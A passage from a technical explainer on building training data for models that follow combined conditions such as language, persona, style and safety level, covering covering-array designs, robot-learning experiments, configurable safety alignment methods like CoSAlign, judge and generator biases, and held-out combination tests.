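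Other work supports the same caution. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that covering more patterns of activity inside a network does not reliably find more defects, so it judges a set of tests by the failures they expose. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) uses covering arrays to choose simulated driving scenes and treats the arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing. In the examples that *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) surveys, combinatorial methods also generate tests, not training data.

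Still, the interactions described so far, between language and style and between persona and safety level, each involve two attributes. A labelling team could therefore reasonably start with pairs, though the software statistics don't show how often three attributes interact in text.

### Seven designs for the 18,000 combinations

The simplest design varies one attribute at a time, as in the additive proof described earlier. The team labels a base, such as formal English from a tutor in a single paragraph at the professional safety level, and its 39 single-attribute variations, 40 combinations in all. The base contains ten pairs of attribute values and each variation adds four, so the design covers 166 pairs, or 24 percent of all possible pairs. Every covered pair includes a base value, so German never appears with casual.

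A diagonal design changes every attribute at each step. The first combination uses the first value of each attribute, the next uses the second value of each, and so on. Attributes with fewer than 20 values start again when they run out. The 20 resulting combinations include every value and cover 171 pairs, or 25 percent. However, because the number of personas (10) is a multiple of the number of styles (5), each persona always appears with the same style, and a model could learn that surveyors are always formal. Similarly, each format always appears with the same safety level, because the number of formats (6) is a multiple of the number of safety levels (3).

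A stair design changes one attribute at a time but keeps each change. It might go from an English tutor to a German tutor, then to a German surveyor, then to a German surveyor who writes lists. Each step pairs one new value with the four unchanged ones, so 40 combinations again cover 166 pairs. Unlike the one-at-a-time design, this one also pairs non-base values with each other. In the running example, however, the last ten steps would change only the language, because the other attributes have no new values left. If those attributes cycle through their values again instead, the design takes 96 combinations.

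Random selection covers more pairs than the one-at-a-time and stair designs for the same number of combinations. On average, 40 random combinations cover about 265 pairs, or 39 percent, but leave out two or three languages. With 200 random combinations, average coverage rises to 83 percent. Covering every pair of a language and a persona would take nearly 1,200 random draws on average.

A covering array for pairs needs at least 200 combinations, because each of the 20 × 10 pairs of a language and a persona needs its own. For these five attributes, 200 are also enough, and a team can build the list without special software:

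1. Number the languages i = 0 to 19 and the personas j = 0 to 9, and include every pair once.
2. Choose the format from the last digit of i + j, dividing the ten digits among the six formats.
3. Choose the style from the remainder when i + 2j is divided by 5.
4. Choose the safety level from the remainder when i + 3j is divided by 5, dividing the five remainders among the three levels.

The resulting list contains all 683 pairs. NIST's free ACTS program builds similar lists for other sets of attributes.

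Covering every triple takes at least 20 × 10 × 6 = 1,200 combinations, which is more than the team's budget of 900. The complete design labels all 18,000 combinations.

| Design | Combinations | Pairs covered | Determines the 40 additive terms? | Determines all 557 terms with two-way interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 20 | 171 (25%) | No | No |
| One at a time | 40 | 166 (24%) | Yes | No |
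| Stair | about 40 | 166 (24%) | Yes | No |
| Random | 40 | about 265 (39%) | Rarely | No |
| Random | 200 | about 569 (83%) | Almost always | No |
| All pairs | 200 | 683 (100%) | Yes | No |
| All triples | at least 1,200 | 683 (100%) | Yes | Possibly |
| Complete | 18,000 | 683 (100%) | Yes | Yes |

#### Covering a pair without learning its interaction

The last two columns of the table matter because a list can include every value, or even every pair, and still leave the attributes' effects undetermined. The diagonal includes all 44 values, but its 20 combinations cannot determine 40 unknown terms. The covering array includes all 683 pairs, but its 200 combinations cannot determine 557 unknown terms.

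A smaller example, adapted from one with three switches in the NIST guide, shows how this happens. Four combinations are enough to cover every pair for three attributes with two values each:

| Language | Style | Format |
|---|---|---|
| English | Formal | Paragraph |
| English | Casual | List |
| German | Formal | List |
| German | Casual | Paragraph |

If the two lists are shorter than the two paragraphs, the cause could be the format or an interaction between language and style. The interaction is (English, formal) − (English, casual) − (German, formal) + (German, casual), which in this design is also the two paragraphs minus the two lists, so the four lengths fit both explanations equally well. More labels for these four combinations would not help separate the two explanations, but labels for a casual German list could.

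Even a list of more than 557 combinations can leave two interactions indistinguishable. To check, a team can build a matrix with one row for each combination on the list and one column for each term, entering 1 where the term applies and 0 elsewhere. The labels can determine every term only if the matrix's rank (its number of linearly independent columns) equals its number of columns. The check takes seconds and needs no labels, so the team can run it before paying for any.

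A covering array that fails this test can still be a good training set. A pretrained model has already learned many of the interactions, and one example of each pair may be enough for it to use what it learned. Whether one is enough depends on the model, so experiments matter more here than counting.

### What robot experiments found

The closest experiments come from robotics, where every demonstration takes human time. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) introduced the diagonal and stair designs under those names and called the one-at-a-time design L. Their attributes were physical conditions such as an object's position or a table's texture.

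In simulation, a robot arm learned to pick up and place an object or to open a door. With two attributes of ten values each, the three designs generally beat random selection. They came close to the complete design's results with 20 changes to the scene instead of 100. With five attributes, only the stair design clearly beat random selection. It was also the only one that improved substantially when the number of demonstrations doubled from 500 to 1,000 without more changes to the scene.

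These comparisons gave each design the same number of changes to the scene, not the same number of combinations. Random selection resets all five attributes each time, so 50 changes produce only 10 random combinations, but 46 in the stair or one-at-a-time designs. Counting changes makes sense when someone has to rearrange a physical scene. In text, an annotator can switch persona, format and style together as easily as one of them, although a change of language may require a different annotator. Random selection would therefore probably do better in a labelling project than it did here. The stair design's advantage over the one-at-a-time design is more likely to hold for text, because those two had equal numbers of combinations.

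The team then trained a real robot to put a fork in a container. Five attributes had four values each, and the team recorded ten demonstrations for each of 16 combinations. When trained with the one-at-a-time design and a large existing set of robot demonstrations, the robot succeeded in 59 of 90 trials on new pairs of values. It succeeded in 28 without the existing set, and in 22 with the existing set but no variation in the new demonstrations. Neither source of data was enough alone, and the existing data played a role similar to a language model's pretraining.

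The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 trials for several attribute pairs, such as fork type with table texture, but in only 2 of 9 for fork position with table height. Fork position and table height both change the movement needed to grasp the fork, so a new combination of the two requires a grasp the robot has never made. Gao and colleagues suggest covering combinations more exhaustively when the attributes interact physically. The equivalent in text would be attributes that change the same words, such as language and style.

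In two unfamiliar kitchens, the stair design succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, the one-at-a-time design in 24, and demonstrations without variation in 1. The difference between 31 and 24 could be due to chance, though it agrees with the simulations. The team did not test random selection on the real robot.

Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Up Strategically*, studied attributes that are closer to a language model's conditions because they appear in the robot's instructions. An instruction such as "Grasp the smallest red cube on the left of the table" sets a verb, size, colour, object and position, and there are 6,480 such instructions. The researchers first measured which attributes a model neglects. They trained it on data in which two attributes always varied together, then gave it instructions that separated them. If N₁ is the number of errors in which the model followed the first attribute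 and N₂ the number in which it followed the second, the dominance of the first is

(N₁ − N₂) / (N₁ + N₂)

Across six models, colour tended to dominate, while verb and size usually had the least influence. The team then built a design called V, named for its shape on a grid. For two attributes, it combines two adjacent diagonals with a column in which the dominant attribute varies while the neglected one stays fixed. The column shows the model that, for example, the same verb can apply to every colour.

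The researchers compared V with random selection and the one-at-a-time design on a real robot, using three tasks with 16 instructions each. Every design had 12 attribute changes, and every result comes from 48 trials.

| Task and demonstrations | One at a time | Random | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buns into steamers, 100 | 22.9% | 37.5% | 54.2% |
| Buns into steamers, 200 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |
| Sauces onto pizza, 100 | 35.4% | 50.0% | 62.5% |
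| Tasks with cups, 100 | 37.5% | 47.9% | 66.7% |

V beat random selection by about 16 percentage points on average. With 100 demonstrations of the bun task, it also beat the complete design, which spread its 100 demonstrations over all 16 instructions. A labelling team with a small budget faces the same trade-off between the number of combinations and the number of labels for each.

The tests included instructions from the training data, so part of V's lead over the one-at-a-time design may come from having trained on more of the test. On a grid of 16, the one-at-a-time design covers 7 instructions and V covers 9 or 10, before the random additions that Qi and colleagues used to equalize the number of changes. In simulation, V reached only 51 percent on pairs of verb and size for one model, compared with 68 percent for random selection, and it had no advantage on pairs of colour and size for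 that model.

Random selection beat the one-at-a-time design in all four rows. The kernel analysis described earlier may explain why. It predicted that answers on new pairs would be too small when every training pair included the same value, as in one-at-a-time data. The one-at-a-time design needs few combinations to measure what each value does, but it looks like a poor choice for the whole training set.

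Both studies concern robots, and no equivalent comparison of these designs on language data seems to exist. Research on instruction data usually measures a different kind of variety. For instance, *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025) maps instructions by meaning, divides the map into a 500 × 500 grid and counts the cells that contain more than one instruction. A data set's questions could fill this map even if all its answers used the same persona. A team could run the comparison by fine-tuning a separate copy of one model on each of several designs, with equal numbers of labels, then testing every copy on the same held-out combinations.

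Until such results exist, the 200-combination covering array is a sensible default for text. It takes little more effort to organize than a random list of the same length, and it includes every pair.

### Adapting the list to a product

The length of a covering array depends on how the team defines its attributes. *M³-Test* makes this point about altered images and questions, where splitting each alteration into a type and a level allows shorter lists but guarantees coverage of fewer combinations. If a team merged persona and style into one attribute with 50 values, covering all pairs would take at least 20 × 50 = 1,000 combinations, but the list would also cover every triple of language, persona and style.

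Attributes with many values increase the number of combinations to label, and the NIST guide advises keeping each attribute to 8 or 10 values. A team could sort its 20 languages into eight groups that mark formality in similar ways, then cover pairs of groups and personas. This needs as few as 80 combinations, but it assumes that languages within a group behave alike, and the team should still label every language at least once.

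Some combinations make no sense or are not offered. If the product's pharmacist persona is never available at the child safety level, for example, the team should change the safety level in those combinations rather than delete them. Each language appears with each persona only once in the 200-combination array, so every deletion would leave some language with no pharmacist example. After changing the levels, the team should check that each affected language still appears with the child level elsewhere.

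Covering-array software can exclude invalid combinations automatically if the team states the rule in advance. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues' guide, deleting the tests that ran Internet Explorer on unsupported systems would also have removed the only test of Linux with a particular network protocol. Given the rule, the program produced a list that covered every valid pair and was one test shorter than the original. The team should also leave invalid pairs out of the total when it calculates coverage, or the figure can never reach 100 percent.

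A covering array gives every pair equal weight, but users request some pairs more often and some carry more risk. If a third of requests are for casual English from the tutor, one combination with English and the tutor is too few. The team can add the most common combinations from its request logs by hand, and use the set-difference measure to find requested pairs that still have no label.

It makes sense to label more of the combinations where mistakes would be serious. A mistake at the child safety level could depend on both the language and the persona, so the team might label every triple of language, persona and safety level, which takes 20 × 10 × 3 = 600 combinations. If the format and style vary between the three safety levels, the same 600 can cover all the other pairs. They may also be enough to determine all 557 terms, and the rank check would show whether they are. The team would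 have 300 combinations left for common requests and for gaps that later tests reveal.

Adding labels by hand can also encourage the shortcut described earlier, in which a model ties a persona to its usual format. When the team adds labels for a common combination, it should therefore also add some that pair the same persona with other formats.

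## Generating data for conditions nobody has labelled

A team that has labelled 900 of its 18,000 combinations can have a language model write responses for some of the other 17,100. This works because the conditions are written as ordinary sentences rather than control codes. A current model can read "answer in casual German, as a building surveyor speaking to a child" and attempt a response, even if no annotator has written one for that condition.

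Such a pipeline usually has four steps. A program pairs a prompt with a condition and writes the condition as a system message. A generator, meaning any model that produces training text, writes one or more responses. A judge, usually also a language model, checks which responses fit the condition. The team then trains a model on the results as instruction data, preference data or both.

### Safety rules built from eight categories

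*Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary et al., 2024) introduces a pipeline of this kind called CoSAlign. It trains a model to follow a safety configuration, a passage in the system prompt that describes what risky content the model may produce. For example, a game studio might allow violent scenes, while a children's publisher might forbid mentions of alcohol.

The researchers grouped their training prompts by similarity, had a language model summarize the risks in the largest groups, and edited the summaries by hand. This gave eight categories, including violence, privacy violations and a catch-all for other harms. A configuration allows or forbids each category, so each category is in effect an attribute with two values, and there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations. Ten handwritten templates word the instructions for each combination differently, for a total of 2,560 written configurations.

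Many configurations make no difference to a given prompt. A rule about drugs, for instance, doesn't change the right answer to a question about burglary. Zhang and colleagues therefore started from the prompt. A classifier based on GPT-4 listed the risks that a response would probably involve, and a program then drew four configurations that stood in different relations to those risks. For a prompt that involves violence and privacy violations, the four might be:

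| Relation to the prompt's risks | Categories allowed | May the model answer in full? |
|---|---|---|
| Allows no risks at all | None | No |
| Allows only some of them | Violence | No |
| Allows all of them | Violence, privacy violations, financial crime | Yes |
| Neither set contains the other | Violence, discrimination | No |

Purely random draws would rarely produce the second relation. Of the 256 subsets, 64 allow both of the prompt's risks, but only two allow one of them and nothing else. Data with all four relations includes the same prompt under both permissive and restrictive rules, so the model can't learn one fixed answer to it.

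A covering array has no equivalent of this step, because it lists conditions without prompts. A team that uses one should choose prompts whose best response depends on the condition. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" is the same at every safety level, so a label for that prompt teaches the model little about safety.

#### Turning rules into preference labels

CoSAlign collects several responses to each prompt and gives each one an error score:

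error = 0.1 × (number of allowed risks) + 3 × (number of forbidden risks) + 1 if the response doesn't address the prompt

GPT-4o labels each response with the risks it contains and whether it addresses the prompt. The preferred response in a pair must contain no forbidden risk, and the rejected one must have a higher error. The table shows the scores of four possible responses under two configurations.

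| Response | Only violence allowed | Violence and privacy violations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer without risky content | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer with violence | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 1 | 1 |
| Full answer with violence and private data | 3.1 | 0.2 |

The refusal ranks above the last response under the first configuration and below it under the second, so a pipeline can get opposite labels for the same two responses without generating new text.

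The labels depend on the judge, GPT-4o, detecting every risk. In one training example, the configuration allowed financial crime, but a response explaining identity theft lost to a refusal because it also involved privacy violations, which were not allowed. If GPT-4o had missed the privacy violations, the response would have scored 0.1 and the refusal 1. Lower scores are better, so the label would have flipped.

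The pipeline produced about 122,000 preference pairs from 39,699 prompts. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on the preferred responses and then applied DPO to the pairs.

### What the CoSAlign test measured

The control score is the average helpfulness of the responses, each rated from 0 to 1 and counted as negative if the response violates the configuration. A refusal scores 0. After CoSAlign training, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.408 on seen configurations and 0.293 on unseen ones. Without the training, but with five worked examples in its prompt, it scored 0.217 and 0.141.

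The rejected responses helped considerably. After fine-tuning on preferred responses alone, the model scored 0.238 on seen configurations, and 17.2 percent of its responses were helpful but unsafe. DPO, which also trains on the rejected responses, reduced that share to 5.2 percent.

The "unseen" risk categories in this test are weapons, drugs and sexual content, which the researchers held out of training. The result comes from three configurations with 400 prompts each: one allows drugs, one allows sexual content, and one allows weapons and violence. Each includes a new value, so none tests a new combination of familiar values. If the training configurations never allowed the three held-out categories, there were still 2⁵ = 32 subsets of the other five. Holding a few of those out of training as well would have tested whether the model could recombine what it had learned.

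Some of the drop between seen and unseen configurations probably occurs because the unseen set is harder. The trained model's score fell by 28 percent between the two sets, but the untrained model's fell by 35 percent.

GPT-4o labelled the training responses and also graded this test, so a mistake it makes consistently could affect both. The researchers therefore had a person grade the model on CoSApien, a set of 200 prompts under five configurations written by specialists. Of the trained model's responses, 77.0 percent were helpful and safe, and 8.0 percent were helpful but unsafe. The figures were 64.5 and 23.5 percent for a comparison model that relied on five examples in its prompt.

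CoSApien's rules also draw finer distinctions than those in the training data. The game studio's configuration, for example, allows blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Only one annotator graded the responses, but CoSApien still gives better evidence that training on template-based rules helps with rules people write themselves than the larger test does.

### Generating conditions instead of responses

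Writing new conditions for existing responses can be less error-prone than writing new responses, because a team can sometimes infer the label from how it built the condition. For *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) took existing conversations and asked a model to propose two new safety categories for each, one that the response would violate and one that it wouldn't. If the proposal is right, adding the violated category to a configuration makes the response unsafe by definition.

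They used this data to train a reward model that scores a response under any written configuration. On responses to the CoSApien prompts, its F1 score, which penalizes both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.946 out of 1. When trained without the generated categories, it scored 0.815, almost the same as the 0.814 of the model they started from, so nearly all of the improvement on this test depended on the variety of written conditions.

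The reward model flagged 84 percent of responses that broke a particular rule. Deleting the rule from the configuration lowered that rate only to about 72 percent, while replacing it with explicit permission lowered it to about 14 percent. Generated conditions should therefore include explicit permissions as well as prohibitions.

In *Beyond Static Alignment*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2026) also derived labels from rules. For each risky prompt, their base model wrote one response that complied, one that redirected the user and one that refused. The policy in force determined which of the three became the training target. They tested the model on 5,361 requests from five risk categories absent from training, choosing at random whether the policy required it to comply or to redirect. A model that always took the same action regardless of the policy would fail about half the time. As in the CoSAlign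 test, however, the categories were new values.

When a condition contains many rules, some will conflict, so generating data for it requires a way to choose between them. *SpecAlign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sampled sets of 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published specification for its models. Each set included rules for every stage of a response and covered as many topics as possible. A fixed priority order settled conflicts, with prohibitions generally ranking above encouragements at the same stage. Training on 277 to 720 generated pairs per set raised average rule compliance from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for the larger GPT-oss-20B. Each rule set had its own training run and test, so these gains don't show whether a model trained on some sets would follow one it wasn't trained on.

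A team with personas and styles needs a similar order of priority. If a formal surveyor has to speak to a child, the team should tell the generator whether formality or simplicity comes first. Otherwise the generator may resolve the conflict differently each time, and the training data will be inconsistent.

### Preferences written for each request

The Multifaceted Collection moves further from a fixed grid because its values differ for every request. Lee and colleagues first wrote 107 example values by hand under four broad dimensions: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each of the collection's 66,000 instructions, GPT-4 Turbo then generated three sets of preferences covering all four dimensions and turned each set into a system message.

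The four dimensions kept the generator on topic. When the researchers let it generate preferences freely, some were irrelevant to the request. For example, a maths problem that mentioned apples led to a preference for information about nutrition.

The collection contains 797,904 distinct values, or about four per system message, so almost every value occurs only once. In a grid, by contrast, a few values recur in many combinations, and coverage and held-out combinations both depend on values that recur. A team that generates conditions this way should therefore also tag each message with broader values, such as "beginner" or "formal", or it cannot measure what its data cover.

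#### New combinations or new wording?

Lee and colleagues trained Janus, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the collection and tested it on 921 cases. These came from 315 instructions in existing benchmarks, each with three new system messages. In human comparisons, Janus matched or beat Mistral 7B Instruct 75.2 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 Turbo 72.4 percent and a 2023 version of GPT-4 66.4 percent.

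To check that the test messages were new, the researchers measured how much of their wording overlapped with the training messages. The average overlap was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Low overlap shows that the wording is new, but not that the values or combinations are. For example, "assume no prior knowledge" and "explain it to a beginner" ask for much the same thing but have no words in common.

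A team could find out whether new wording or a new combination causes failures by testing trained and held-out combinations, each in both familiar and new wording. If the model fails at casual German, a held-out combination, in both wordings but succeeds at casual English, a trained one, in both, the problem is the combination.

Another experiment measured how much Janus gained from training with conditions. GPT-4 Turbo graded responses from 1 to 5. A version trained on generally helpful responses, without system messages, averaged 3.88. Training on the collection's responses without their system messages raised the average to 4.01, and including the messages raised it to 4.17. Nearly half of the improvement came from the responses alone, so a better score on a test like this is only partly evidence that a model has learned to follow conditions.

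More data of the same kind added little. A version of Janus trained on a third of the examples scored 4.14.

### Choosing which skills to combine

Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* that the choice of combinations matters even for synthetic text, which is cheap enough that a team might combine values at random. Their method, STEPS, combines skills such as mathematical optimization and concurrent programming. Skills differ from attributes such as language or persona, but they also have too many combinations to cover.

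STEPS first tags existing instructions with skills and records how often each pair occurs together. It then merges skills that often appear together into groups, and groups into larger groups, until they form a tree. To build a combination, it starts with one skill and looks for the next skill that adds the most information:

gain = Σ ( g(α) / V ) · log₂( vol(parent of α) / vol(α) )

For a group of skills α, the volume vol(α) is the total weight of its skills' connections, and g(α) is the weight of the connections that leave the group. V is the volume of the whole network. The sum covers the levels of the tree that contain the new skill but none of the skills already chosen.

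Suppose the whole network has a volume of 100. A candidate skill with a volume of 5 belongs to a group with a volume of 20, and connections with a weight of 8 lead out of that group. If the skills chosen so far belong to the same group, only the candidate counts, and the gain is 0.05 × log₂(20/5) = 0.10. If they belong elsewhere, the group counts too and adds 0.08 × log₂(100/20) = 0.19, so the gain is 0.29. The gain is therefore higher for skills that rarely occur together.

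This rule, taken to its extreme, produces combinations that make little sense, so STEPS searches nearby branches of the tree first and widens the search gradually. Training without that restriction lowered Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct's score on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 45.4 to 35.1, while training with it gave a score of 45.7.

In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues varied the number of skills per example. Each training set contained 4,000 single-skill examples plus 500 that combined a fixed number of skills. Adding pairs raised the WildBench score from −22.75 to 23.91, and adding groups of six raised it to 27.19. A mixture of one to six skills reached 31.52. If that mixture included all the fixed-number sets, it had 2,000 more examples than the six-skill version, which could explain part of its lead. Still, adding pairs produced a much larger gain than any later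 step. These results give a team with five attributes a reason to generate examples with two, three and four stated attributes as well as complete combinations.

The main comparison was with Instruct-SkillMix, which pairs skills at random, and Alpaca, an older set of 52,000 generated examples. STEPS and Instruct-SkillMix used 4,000 examples each.

| WildBench score | No further training | Alpaca | Instruct-SkillMix | STEPS |
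|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | −25.7 | −6.1 | 19.7 | 23.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 34.2 | 5.0 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 45.4 | −11.4 | 39.6 | 45.7 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 28.6 | −14.8 | 10.3 | 29.0 |

STEPS beat both alternatives in every row, but it improved the three instruct models by only 0.3 to 2.1 points over no further training. Its larger advantage was avoiding the damage that the other data did. A team that starts from a capable assistant should therefore include the untouched model in its comparisons, because without that baseline, data that merely does no harm may seem to help.

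WildBench doesn't hold out particular skill combinations, so these scores show better general performance but don't isolate compositional generalization. Wei and colleagues also built SkillBench, a test with two to seven skills per task, but they used it to compare existing models, not to measure the effect of STEPS training. GPT-4.1 wrote and graded SkillBench.

### When the generator fails on the same combinations

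Generators are often worst at the combinations that most need generated data. A rare combination has few human examples, and the generator was probably trained on few of them too. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024), models were on average 9.7 percent less steerable towards personas with unusual combinations of traits than towards typical ones. The difference was largest for political personas. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes models that refused to play personas they treated as contradictory.

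Safety training adds another bias. When a team asks a model for examples of unsafe responses, the examples reflect the model's training rather than the team's policy, according to *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026). Jiang and colleagues had the same trouble when they asked a model to rewrite safety guidelines at different levels of strictness. The supposedly looser versions sometimes led a classifier to flag more responses. They kept a pair of guidelines only if they were confident that the stricter one flagged at least 95 percent of the responses the looser one flagged.

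A response can also satisfy each requirement separately but fail to satisfy them together. Wei and colleagues print a generated dialogue that combines mathematical optimization with programming. The task is to find three dimensions for a vault compartment that add up to 24 and multiply to 160. The answer finds a correct solution, rounds it to 8, 14.63 and 1.37, and then gives a program that stops with an error unless the product is within 0.01 of 160. The product of the rounded numbers is 160.34, so the program always stops with an error. A reader who checked the mathematics and the code separately could easily miss this.

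Lee and colleagues' data give a rough estimate of how common such failures are. Nine annotators checked the reference answers for the Janus test, which GPT-4 Turbo had written in much the same way as the training responses. They rated 70 percent as good and 6.3 percent as poor. The other 23.7 percent followed the user's instruction but not the system message. If the same share of the training responses have this fault, about 47,000 of the 197,000 train the model to ignore part of its condition.

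The researchers removed only 24 of the original 945 test cases, so many of the flawed answers must have stayed in the test. The preference pairs may have a similar problem, because no judge checked their labels. A label may be wrong if the response ignores the message it was written for, and later projects that reuse the pairs, such as *SyRuP*, also reuse any wrong labels.

### When the judge shares the error

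Teams often use a judge to remove bad responses, but a judge that makes the same mistakes as the generator will fail to remove responses containing them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. Some judges also overestimated the accuracy of models from the same company. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favoured models trained on the judges' own outputs or those of related models.

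Suppose a generator writes 1,000 responses for a surveyor speaking to a child, and 200 of them are too technical. A judge that misses 10 percent of the failures lets 20 through, so 2.4 percent of the accepted responses are wrong. If the judge shares the generator's blind spot and misses half, 100 get through and the error rate is 11 percent. The judge approved every accepted response in both cases, so its own figures don't show which error rate applies.

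One remedy is to use judges from several developers. Si and colleagues took a majority vote among three safety models to reduce the influence of any one model. This helps only when the judges make different mistakes, and three models that perform poorly in a language may all mislabel its polite forms.

It is less clear that using several generators helps. *More is Less* (2025) found that preference pairs built from several models' responses worked about as well as other generated data for general tasks but performed poorly for safety training, where models learned better from their own outputs. For safety data, a team may therefore do better with one generator and several judges than with several generators and one judge.

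### Human checks that reveal the problem

An overall quality rating can miss the failures that matter for conditional training. Annotators in Lee and colleagues' study found many of these failures because they could mark an answer as suitable for the instruction but not for the system message. A team should go further and ask annotators about each attribute separately, since a response in excellent German may still be in the wrong persona.

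Agreement between people and model judges also varies by attribute. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) compared a model judge with expert annotators on 1,920 responses, sampled to cover five aspects of quality. The judge and annotators agreed on 98.4 percent of safety judgements but only 84.8 percent of judgements about how proactive a response was. A judge that is reliable on safety may still need checking on style.

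Human checks can also improve the judge's definitions. Zhang and colleagues found that people agreed with their GPT-4 classifier 83 percent of the time when it used their eight categories, compared with 65 percent when it used a longer existing list whose categories overlapped more. If annotators and the judge often disagree about what counts as "casual", the team should probably rewrite the definition before generating more data.

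The sample should include enough examples of each rare combination. A random sample of 500 responses spread evenly over 200 language and persona pairs has only two or three per pair, too few to spot a pair that fails a quarter of the time. The team can instead use the judge's rejection rates to decide which combinations to sample more heavily. If the judge rejects 5 percent of responses for most personas but 30 percent for surveyors speaking to children, that combination should get a larger sample. A low rejection rate could mean that the responses are good or that the judge misses the same errors the generating model makes, so the sample should also include some rare combinations that the judge accepts.

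Reviewing 50 accepted responses from one combination is enough to find a serious problem. If reviewers find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 6 percent. If they find 12, the estimate is 24 percent, plus or minus about 12 points. In a similarly sized manual check, Jiang and colleagues inspected 100 guideline pairs that had passed their statistical filter and agreed with the intended order in 85 of them. Even a strict automatic filter therefore left a substantial number of doubtful labels.

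If a combination has a high error rate, generating more responses with the same model will mostly reproduce the error. That combination is a good candidate for the 300 that the team reserved for human labelling. The team can then show the new human examples to the generator and check another 50 responses before using it for that combination again.

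## Testing on combinations left out of training

A team that fills its gaps with generated responses may end up with training data for all 18,000 combinations. It then can't test whether the model generalizes to new ones. Before generating anything, the team should therefore choose some combinations to keep out of both the human labels and the generated data. If casual German is held out, for example, the training data can't include even a few generated responses in casual German.

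Zhong and colleagues show how to choose which combinations to leave out of training in CompMCTG, their 2024 benchmark. It uses four collections of reviews labeled for two to four attributes.

| Collection | Attributes (number of values) | Combinations | Training texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp: restaurants | Sentiment (2), writer's gender (2), cuisine (5), tense (2) | 40 | 70,000 |
| Amazon: products | Sentiment (2), topic (6) | 12 | 120,000 |
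| YELP: restaurants | Sentiment (2), tense (2), singular or plural person (2) | 8 | 24,000 |
| Mixture: films, hotels, tablets and cars | Sentiment (2), topic (4) | 8 | 4,800 |

The researchers trained models on some of a collection's combinations, then compared their accuracy on trained and held-out ones. They divided the combinations in three ways, always keeping every value somewhere in the training data:

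- Leave one out: the model trains on all combinations except one. The reported result is the average over every possible choice.
- Hard halves: the model trains on half of the combinations, chosen so that the two halves differ as much as possible in their pairs of values.
- Fewest combinations: the model trains on as few combinations as can still include every value, such as 5 of the 40 in Fyelp. This is the diagonal design described earlier.

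The leave-one-out split holds out each combination in turn, so an unusually difficult combination can't distort the comparison. This requires 68 training runs per method across the four collections. Zhong and colleagues advise researchers with limited resources to use the other two splits.

Leaving out one combination is also an easy test when there are many attributes. If a team removes one Fyelp combination, every pair of its values still appears in at least three other combinations. In Amazon and Mixture, a combination is itself a pair, so removing it removes the pair. For a model trained with control codes, the compositional gap was 1.6 percent on Fyelp and 10.9 percent on Mixture, though Mixture also has far fewer texts, which may explain some of the difference.

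### Finding a hard split

To build the hard halves, Zhong and colleagues measure how often each pair of values occurs in each half. For a set C of combinations with m attributes, the frequency of the pair (a, b) is

f(a, b) = (combinations in C that contain both a and b) / ( |C| · m(m − 1)/2 )

The denominator is the total number of pairs in C, so the frequencies add up to one. If a pair has frequency p in the training half and q in the held-out half, then

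divergence = 1 − Σ pᵅ · q¹⁻ᵅ

The sum covers all pairs, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the relative weight of the two halves. The sum measures how much the two halves overlap in their pairs, and the divergence is 1 minus the sum. The divergence is 0 if every pair is equally common in both halves and 1 if the halves have no pair in common.

Take three attributes with two values each: English or German, formal or casual, paragraph or list. They make eight combinations and 12 different pairs. Here are two ways to choose the training half:

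| Even split | Hard split |
|---|---|
| English, formal, paragraph | English, formal, paragraph |
| English, casual, list | English, formal, list |
| German, formal, list | English, casual, list |
| German, casual, paragraph | German, casual, list |

In the even split, all 12 pairs appear once in each half. Each adds 1/12 to the sum, so the divergence is 0. In the hard split, six pairs appear once in each half and the other six appear in only one half. The sum is 6/12 and the divergence is 0.5, the highest possible here if every value must appear in training. The training half contains no formal German, German paragraphs or casual paragraphs.

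The even split is the small covering array from earlier, and the hard split is a stair design. Training on a good list therefore makes the remaining combinations an easy test. If a team labels the 200-combination covering array and tests on some of the other 17,800, every pair of values in the test will have appeared in training. The test would measure how the model handles new groups of three or more values, but not new pairs.

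Fyelp's 40 combinations can form equal halves in about 138 billion ways, too many to check, so the search starts from a random split. It moves a combination out of the training half if that raises the divergence, then looks for one to move back in. After repeating these steps, it keeps the split if the divergence passes a set threshold, then starts again from another random split. Zhong and colleagues averaged their results for Fyelp and YELP over ten such splits. No search is possible for Amazon and Mixture, because each combination is a single pair and two halves never share one. Their hard halves are the same as the fewest-combinations split.

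With random halves of Fyelp, the gap was close to zero for both the control-code model and DCG, the method by Zeng and colleagues that generates control vectors from the requested attributes. With the hard halves found by the search, the gap was 5.7 percent for the control-code model and 2.0 percent for DCG. A random split tests almost no new pairs, because a random half misses on average fewer than two of Fyelp's 42 pairs of values.

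The share of combinations used in training matters too. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), image generators trained on 75 percent of colour-shape combinations got both attributes right on every held-out combination. That result is weak evidence of how well a model would do after training on 1 or 5 percent of its combinations.

### Results by type of method

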